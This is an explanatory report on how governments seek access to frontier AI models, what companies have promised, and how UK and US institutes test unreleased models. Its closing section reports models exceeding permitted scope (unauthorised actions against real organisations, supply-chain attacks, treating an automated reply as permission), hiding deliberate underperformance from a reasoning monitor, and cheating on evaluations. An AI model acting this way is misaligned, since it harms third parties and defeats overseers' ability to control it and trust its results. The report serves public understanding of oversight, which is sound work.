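# What governments expect of AI companies: access to powerful models, time to review them, and answers to official requests

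## What does a government ask for when it asks for access to an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model writes text and code, reads images and answers expert science questions, while most earlier AI software did a single job. A model's developer ("provider" in European Union law) is the company that trains it and decides on its release. Since 2023, governments have asked developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to let officials examine their models. They often ask for pre-release access, meaning access before the developer offers the model to the public.

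Officials cannot judge a frontier model from public information, partly because the developer is the first to learn what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts. It reports that in 2025 several companies announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts in the companies' own tests, or that they could not rule out a dangerous level of ability. Some then released models with extra safeguards (training, filters and monitors that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests) because testing had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. The report also finds that policymakers have little information about how developers test and monitor their models, or about how well the protections work.

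The other difficulty is that AI systems spread quickly. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week, and adoption had been faster than it was for the personal computer. If nobody finds a dangerous ability before release, many people will soon have access to it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Governments seek pre-release access to try to get some of the evidence while it can still change a decision.

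### Who asks

In the United States, the main contact for companies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reports. It changed its name again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new name and describes much the same job, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

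CAISI receives $10 million a year and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing a report by The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. The Associated Press puts the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which would give UK AISI roughly $80 million a year. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. It is the only regulator of the three, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes developers as reluctant to give it access for this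 reason.

### Three purposes

Press reports use the word "access" for three requests that have rather little in common.

One reason governments ask for access is to find out, before a model is released, what harm it could do if people misused it or if it acted on its own. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

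A government may instead want to use the model for defence. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the Department of Homeland Security to help public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools. Where appropriate, these include "covered frontier models", the order's term for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The order's examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A water company that wants to find the flaws in its control software before a criminal does needs a working product and help running it, rather than a chemical-weapons score.

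The third purpose is to investigate conduct, usually after something has gone wrong. The Associated Press mentions a case in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, without a person prompting each one) sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. To find out how this happened, an authority would need the agent's instructions and the log of its actions much more than a fresh copy of the model to experiment on. Authorities usually seek such material through a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers with a deadline. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after incidents, points out that an outside regulator typically starts with only the model's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn anything deeper.

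RUSI instead sorts access by whether it goes to governments, independent evaluators or cyber defenders. Purpose is a better guide to a particular request, because a single government can be tester, customer and investigator at once. Executive Order 14409 already combines the first two roles. It proposes that officials see a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive a model ahead of the public, and that officials help choose those partners. A company can reasonably agree to one of these requests and refuse another, so readers of a headline that it "denied the government access" cannot tell which it refused.

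### How deep the access goes

Requests also differ in depth. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It covers outside evaluators in general, including government institutes, and treats access to the model, information about it and time to study it as things a company can grant separately.

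The shallowest form of access is documents and answers from staff. These can cover the training data, the company's deployment plans, its own test results and its safeguards. This information helps officials interpret their own test results correctly. For instance, if a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be following an instruction that the company has placed in front of every conversation. Officials can find out which by reading that instruction. The risk to the company of sharing information varies enormously. A yes-or-no assurance reveals almost nothing; OpenAI once gave one to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full test transcripts can contain hazardous biology or ways round the safeguards, and a detailed account of the training data is worth money to a competitor. Officials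 who have only documents must also trust the company that they are accurate.

A government can also ask to use the model through the same interface as customers, where officials type requests and study the responses. This is called black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of AI companies, says most outside evaluations currently work this way. The company reveals very little confidential information. But the product's protections are on, so the model may refuse to do something it is able to do, and limits on the number of requests can leave officials with too few results for sound statistics. Final answers can also be misleading. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way, which only a record of every step would show.

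Testing a version with safeguards reduced or removed shows what the model could do for somebody who had got past its protections. The company can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse requests. Officials still see only inputs and outputs, but they get much closer to the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, according to NIST. Sharing them is risky for the company because a dishonest evaluator could use the unprotected model to help with a real cyberattack, and notes on which tricks defeat the safeguards would be valuable to anyone who stole them.

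Access to a model's internal workings gives evaluators more than its answers. With limited access, which Charnock and colleagues call grey-box, they can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 300 times has about a 3% chance of seeing it even once. With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Full, or white-box, access also lets evaluators see the signals inside the network as it runs and retrain the model as they choose. Researchers have used such methods to find dangerous abilities that questioning alone missed. But the probabilities also help an outsider work out the model's size and design and, in extreme cases, reconstruct parts of the model itself.

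The deepest form of access is a copy of the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers has the model. Officials with a copy could run any test for as long as they liked, without the developer watching. A thief who took the copy could do the same and could try to train the safeguards away. Papers use the term "white-box" differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it for possession of the weights and training data, which normally only the owner has, while Charnock and colleagues also allow for white-box study through a controlled connection, with the weights still on the developer's servers. The difference matters a great deal to a company. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor NIST's announcement of its agreements mentions handing over weights. NIST does say that the agreements support testing in classified environments,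 but it doesn't explain how a model gets there.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks of deeper access with precautions such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire and supervised reading rooms. They take much of their evidence from other industries, and they concede that some of the most promising technical tools for letting an evaluator study a model without seeing its secrets are not yet efficient enough to use reliably at scale. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

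It is hard to tell what the US government now asks for in practice. The order refers only to "access", subject to confidentiality and security requirements, and leaves the details to a voluntary framework. The White House finalised that framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What obliges a company to say yes

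Some requests rest only on a voluntary commitment, which is a promise to a government that no law requires a company to make or keep. At the White House on September 29, 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed one covering internal controls and audits of frontier models. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The law firm Arnold & Porter observes in *What's In A Name?* that such promises may still come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

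A testing agreement is a firmer arrangement, in which one company and one government body negotiate written terms of access. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, provided for access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover other frontier developers. RUSI says that a government can more easily pressure companies that negotiate individually, without a common standard.

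Cooperation on this basis can also lapse. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

A company can refuse a government's request for access to a model unless the law requires it to agree. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office powers to demand information and evaluate models, and companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the term.

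A company can be under pressure to grant a request that is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409 describes a voluntary scheme, but ten days after signing it, the same administration used export-control powers against Anthropic in the dispute over its Claude Mythos models. RUSI concludes that a government can compel what a company has so far offered voluntarily, and companies deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme are presumably aware of this.

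### What taking a powerful model seriously involves

A developer that takes a powerful model seriously acts in ways officials can observe. It tests the model before release, including a version without safeguards, because testing the protected version reveals little about what a determined attacker could extract. It also allows for the possibility that its tests missed something. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

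Governments expect a company to tell them about a model early. The US order invites developers to ask, while a model is still in development, whether it will count as a covered frontier model. Governments also expect a review window, the time between the start of their access and the model's release. Access has to start early enough for a bad result to change the release. Finally, they expect the company to answer questions, including unwelcome ones. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the US scheme to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of simulated attacks.

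Acting on the findings is the most demanding part, since it can mean adding safeguards, limiting who gets the model, delaying it, or not releasing it at all. Several developers have written such measures into their safety frameworks. As Bengio and colleagues summarised them in February 2026, Meta's framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk level, and OpenAI's called for a halt to further development at its "critical" level until specified safeguards were in place. In the United States, companies still set and apply these rules themselves. Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licence or clearance before release, so officials who find something alarming under that scheme can warn the developer, but the developer decides what to do about it.

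## What have companies promised governments, and have they kept the promises?

Since American developers make the final decision on their own releases, a lot depends on what they have said they will do. Between July 2023 and September 2026, leading companies took part in four joint statements on safety, two at the White House and one each at summits in Britain and South Korea. In all four, the companies said a good deal about testing but much less about letting a government do any of it.

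### The White House commitments, July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the earliest of these promises, to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments on subjects from cybersecurity to watermarks.

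The companies accepted a duty to make sure their products are safe "before introducing them to the public". For major releases, they promised internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. In the second commitment, they agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They also agreed to engage closely with governments "as appropriate". None of the eight commitments required a company to give officials access to an unreleased model.

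The companies did not say how early they would share information, how much they would share, or what they would do if the red-teaming went badly. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out at the time.

The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that wording excluded a model that only matched the best rival's. When the second group signed, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations.

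### The Bletchley statement, November 2023

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, explicitly addressed testing by governments. The chair's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or parts of companies as participants. The companies include xAI and the French developer Mistral, neither of which had joined the White House commitments.

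The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and agreed that tests for harmful capabilities should take place before and after deployment, but nobody explicitly promised access. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which a government could fulfil by overseeing a private firm's evaluations. That role applied to models developed within a government's own country, which would have excluded most of the leading models for Britain, although the statement preserved the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is deployed. The statement did not set a review period, a depth of access or a consequence for a model that did badly.

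British ministers described firmer commitments than the statement contains. The UK government (2023) announced that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". A week later, ministers went further and welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to let the UK's new institute test their frontier models before deployment, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The companies may well have given such assurances in conversation, but the statement does not include them. Within six months, people were accusing companies of breaking a promise that only the government had put in writing.

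### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. The list in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* includes companies from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Canada and France as well as the large American developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that others joined later.

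These commitments came closest to dealing with a bad result. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. But the companies choose the thresholds and judge whether a model has reached them.

The signatories agreed to disclose "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in their testing. The words "if at all" mean that a company can exclude every government from its testing and still comply, as long as it discloses this. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* explains that companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still give fuller details to "trusted actors"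 such as governments. The Seoul text gives governments a stronger claim to information than the two earlier texts, but it gives them no claim to access the model and sets no deadline for companies to provide information.

### The White House Accord, September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, were not among them. The Accord is about a page long and consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits":

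- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment meaning, roughly, that a model behaves as its developer intends) and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

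In the Accord's text, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies do not offer officials a model to test, advance notice of a release, or a copy of the auditor's findings. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. If a result is bad, the Accord requires the company to fix the problem, but not to delay the release until it has done so.

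The emphasis on internal controls stems from accidents during testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. An auditor who watches the company's own testing might be in time to prevent an accident of that kind, whereas officials who receive a finished model shortly before its release would be too late.

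Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His vice president praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The Accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3, 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the companies and set some, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027. Each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by that date to review compliance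 with the Accord.

Like the Accord, these milestones concern internal controls and auditors, so a company could meet all of them on time without any official seeing a model. Outsiders can at least check some of them. By New Year's Day, they should be able to ask each company who its auditor is. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor saw anything important, because the milestones do not require publication of the findings.

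### What the 2023 signatories could show

The most systematic check on any of these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

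The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed a year after most of the others. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; only the lower figure fits the individual scores they describe.)

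Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing information with governments. They got it for their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. All 16 belonged to a consortium run by the same institute, but membership did not count because the researchers found no evidence that companies passed non-public information to the government through it.

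The score of two out of 16 may be too low, because a company that briefed officials in confidence would have scored zero, and most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish what they had done. It may also give the two companies that passed too much credit, since an agreement that permits testing does not prove that useful testing took place. The score is also out of date. Google and Microsoft made agreements with CAISI in May 2026, so by the same standard they would presumably earn the point now.

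The overall average also needs careful interpretation. Several companies received full marks for watermarking audio and images because they make no models that produce either. The scores also don't show that the promises caused the conduct. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original signatories did better because the commitments were closer to their existing practices. The study does establish that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, a careful outsider could not confirm nearly half of what they had promised.

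### Whether British testers got access in 2024

The AI Safety Newsletter relayed a 2024 Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the UK institute before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's Nick Clegg told Politico that companies could not satisfy every jurisdiction separately, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

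Politico's account may be incomplete, because it relied on unnamed people close to the matter and neither companies nor institutes usually discuss tests of unreleased models. But it is consistent with the public record. The headline results in the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024) came from models that were already publicly available. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, a commentary from the same month, concluded that the UK institute's approach was so far failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe.

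The companies fell well short of what ministers had told Parliament to expect, but they broke no definite promise in the Bletchley statement, because they had never agreed in it to hand over a model to the UK or anyone else. Clark's and Clegg's objections were practical. A written agreement could have dealt with them by naming the institute that tests first and the number of days it gets, but the statement specified neither.

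### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The next dispute concerned Google DeepMind, which had come out best in Politico's report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said that it beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card with it. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics considered the omission a violation of both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments.

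According to TIME, a senior Google manager said on April 3 that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the full launch. But Google had already offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It published a short model card 22 days after release and details of specific safety evaluations on April 28, nearly five weeks after release. Google wrote in those details that outside testers had taken part, but it did not name them or say whether they included a government.

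In July a member of the UK Parliament asked the government whether it had assessed Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied in *Google* (2025) that "we expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements". She mentioned continuing discussions with developers and welcomed Google's latest safety framework, but did not say whether Google had complied.

Sixty UK parliamentarians from several parties then signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter and now lists 63 signatories. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model,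 with the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini with the UK institute only after the release, although a reader could easily take the reply to mean that the government had tested the model before then.

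The parliamentarians were right about the substance. Google did not say for five months whether a government had tested the model, and the Seoul signatories had specifically agreed to disclose how governments take part, one of the few things they did agree to disclose. Google's late publication is easier to defend, since neither the Seoul text nor the 2023 commitments set a deadline. Government testing after release did not breach the Seoul text either, because the companies had never promised governments access before release.

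Other companies have used the same kind of gap. Nolan reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", and that Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. TIME adds that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and still had no safety report for it in late August. If a promise covers the "deployment" of a "frontier" model and the company defines both words, the company can largely decide whether the promise applies.

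### How a promise ends

Companies' support for a voluntary commitment can weaken without anyone withdrawing it. After the November 2024 presidential election, a FedScoop reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they still stood by their promises to President Biden, for the article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some said they did, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' commitments, which appear to remain in force.

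Anthropic openly withdrew a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge used to be in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. The third version of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace.

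That argument has some force, since a pause by one company protects nobody from another company's model. But it also means that the pledge's value to a government now depends on what Anthropic's rivals do and on Anthropic's own estimate of its lead. The Seoul commitments have the same weakness, because they leave the thresholds and procedures to frameworks that each company writes and can rewrite. Governments have no say in those changes, even if they have planned around the earlier version.

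Companies have also made new promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. An evaluator working inside a company could see far more, and much earlier, than one given a finished model for a few days. But these evaluators would come from third parties, and neither pledge gives a government the right to appoint them or to read what they write. The December milestones do not show whether either company has kept its pledge, because they set a date for hiring an external auditor, who might visit once a year, and do not mention embedded evaluators.

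### Do voluntary promises lead anywhere?

One defence of these commitments is that they create lasting expectations. The Gemini dispute partly supports this. In the spring, Google ignored a journalist's question about government testing. It answered in August, when 60 parliamentarians could quote its promise back to it. Without the Seoul text, they would have had much less to complain about. But the pressure only got Google to disclose a fact about a model that had already been on the market for five months, and the company faced few consequences beyond some bad press. Reputational pressure works best when outsiders can tell whether a company has kept its word, so Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of compliance and require companies to report on their progress.

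Commitments can also serve as drafts for legislation. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes many of the Accord's principles, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation. It finds similar ideas in state laws on transparency, incident reporting and audits. But some of those laws are older than the Accord, so the Accord may have drawn on them. The EU's Code of Practice is a clearer case of a voluntary text with legal weight.

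A promise might also matter in court. The Federal Trade Commission can act against American businesses that deceive consumers, so a company that advertises a safety practice it does not follow risks legal action. But most of these promises are too vague to be proven false. It would be difficult to prove, for example, that a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information. A claim to have hired an external auditor by December 31 is either true or false, so the December milestones probably carry more legal risk than the whole of the 2023 text. Company lawyers' concern about that risk may be why the board committees only "aim" to meet by the end of January.

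The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Critics reply that voluntary commitments delay the laws that would replace them. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the commitments "are just not working" and called for "real regulation". There is circumstantial evidence for the claim that they delay laws. Peter Kyle, who became the UK's technology secretary in 2024, had said while campaigning that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by August 2025 no such law existed. The US administration has presented the Accord as an alternative to regulation. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn their controls into law as the technology develops, but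 they do not say when.

The evidence that the promises caused the delay is weaker. TIME attributes the British delay to the government's wish to align with the Trump administration, which had little interest in AI rules with or without the Accord. American states kept passing laws while the 2023 commitments were in force. If no law was coming, a voluntary promise was better than nothing. The next president revoked Biden's executive order, but the companies' commitments remained in place, at least on paper.

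The delay argument is stronger for government access. Copying the Seoul commitments into law would give officials some right to information. Copying the Accord would require every developer to hire an auditor, but officials would still have no right to see a model before its release.

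## How do government institutes test a model before release?

American and British officials test unreleased models under testing agreements with the developers, and very little of what those agreements contain is public.

### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Both were memorandums of understanding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute and the companies would research ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

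MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the Trump administration has since renegotiated both agreements to fit its own priorities. CAISI announced the three new agreements on May 5, 2026. In 2024 the institute wrote mainly about safety, but NIST's 2026 announcement concerns national security, and one stated aim is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A company that submits a model for a safety check now also shows the government how far ahead of its foreign rivals it is.

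Evaluators from other parts of government can join CAISI's testing, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts whom CAISI convenes from several agencies. This presumably lets CAISI, a small unit, use specialists it could not afford to hire.

NIST announced these agreements without publishing their texts. Its announcements leave out how much notice a company must give before a release, how long CAISI may keep what it receives, and which other agencies may see it. Most of the test results are also secret. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

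CAISI cannot block a release, because no clearance is mandatory. NIST calls the changes companies make after a test "voluntary product improvements". If a company ignores an alarming result, the public may never learn about the result.

The center's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

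### Britain's arrangements

UK AISI also depends on voluntary agreements. It collaborates with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day that CAISI did. Its work is broader than CAISI's. The Microsoft partnership, for example, covers research on how society can withstand the effects of AI as well as tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. Posts listed on the institute's website also cover persuasion, flattery and the monitors that companies use to watch their own models internally. Testing those monitors requires access to a company's internal systems as well as to a model.

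The clearest difference between the British and American institutes is that UK AISI publishes more. Some of what is known about American testing comes from joint work published on UK AISI's website, including evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so its access to models can depend on another government as well as on the companies. In September 2026, around the time of the refusals that Kelly described, press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. UK AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

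The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. Narayan did concede that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

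### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a pre-release evaluation runs, because both organisations wrote about it. OpenAI summarised the findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day, September 3. UK AISI published its own report on September 28.

An evaluation starts with a decision about what to test. With Astra, UK AISI examined whether the model kept to its instructions during security work, whether it would sabotage research on AI safety, and how well a monitor could follow its reasoning. Neither UK AISI nor the developer has published the discussions that settled this list. The list left out a lot, and according to the system card, the alignment tests covered only "a small band of undesired behaviors".

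Governments also like to use tests that the developer has never seen, because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. CAISI and the company Scale AI built one called DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale's Max Fenkell said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* that the builders keep the questions away from models so that governments can trust the results.

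The developer then has to provide access. UK AISI received Astra before its public release and tested it with its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, turned off. At least some of the testing went through OpenAI's programming interface, so the weights presumably stayed on the company's servers. The evaluators also read some of Astra's raw reasoning, the notes the model writes before it answers. Customers normally see only summaries of these notes.

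The institute also needs a safe place to run a model without the model's usual protections. UK AISI learned this in July 2026, after it gave several models a hacking exercise with access to the live internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The activity went on from July 25 to 28, and the institute contained it within about an hour of discovering it. According to its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, all the attempts failed and caused no harm as far as the institute knows.

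UK AISI has since changed its security, and it ran the Astra test inside a simulation that touched no live systems. In October, American agencies published voluntary advice for anyone testing models of this kind. They recommend blocking all network connections except those on an approved list, and planting decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area (from The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

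Next, the evaluators run each task many times. One of the Astra tests gave the model a security job and told it which systems it could touch. UK AISI tested whether it would go beyond them and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack on simulated outsiders in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. An evaluator who ran the task only once would have had about a 70% chance of missing the problem in Astra.

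To check whether unclear instructions were the cause, UK AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

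Evaluators who measure what a model can do must also get its best performance out of it, which is called elicitation. This mostly takes time and computing power. UK AISI found that the usual limits on computing power affect how capable a model appears. In another test of Astra, described below, the median run took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator who stopped each run after a day would have recorded most of the successes as failures.

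It will be harder to measure the full abilities of a model that can hide them. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it underperforms on its own initiative. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it did try this covertly. Cheating can also make scores too high. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

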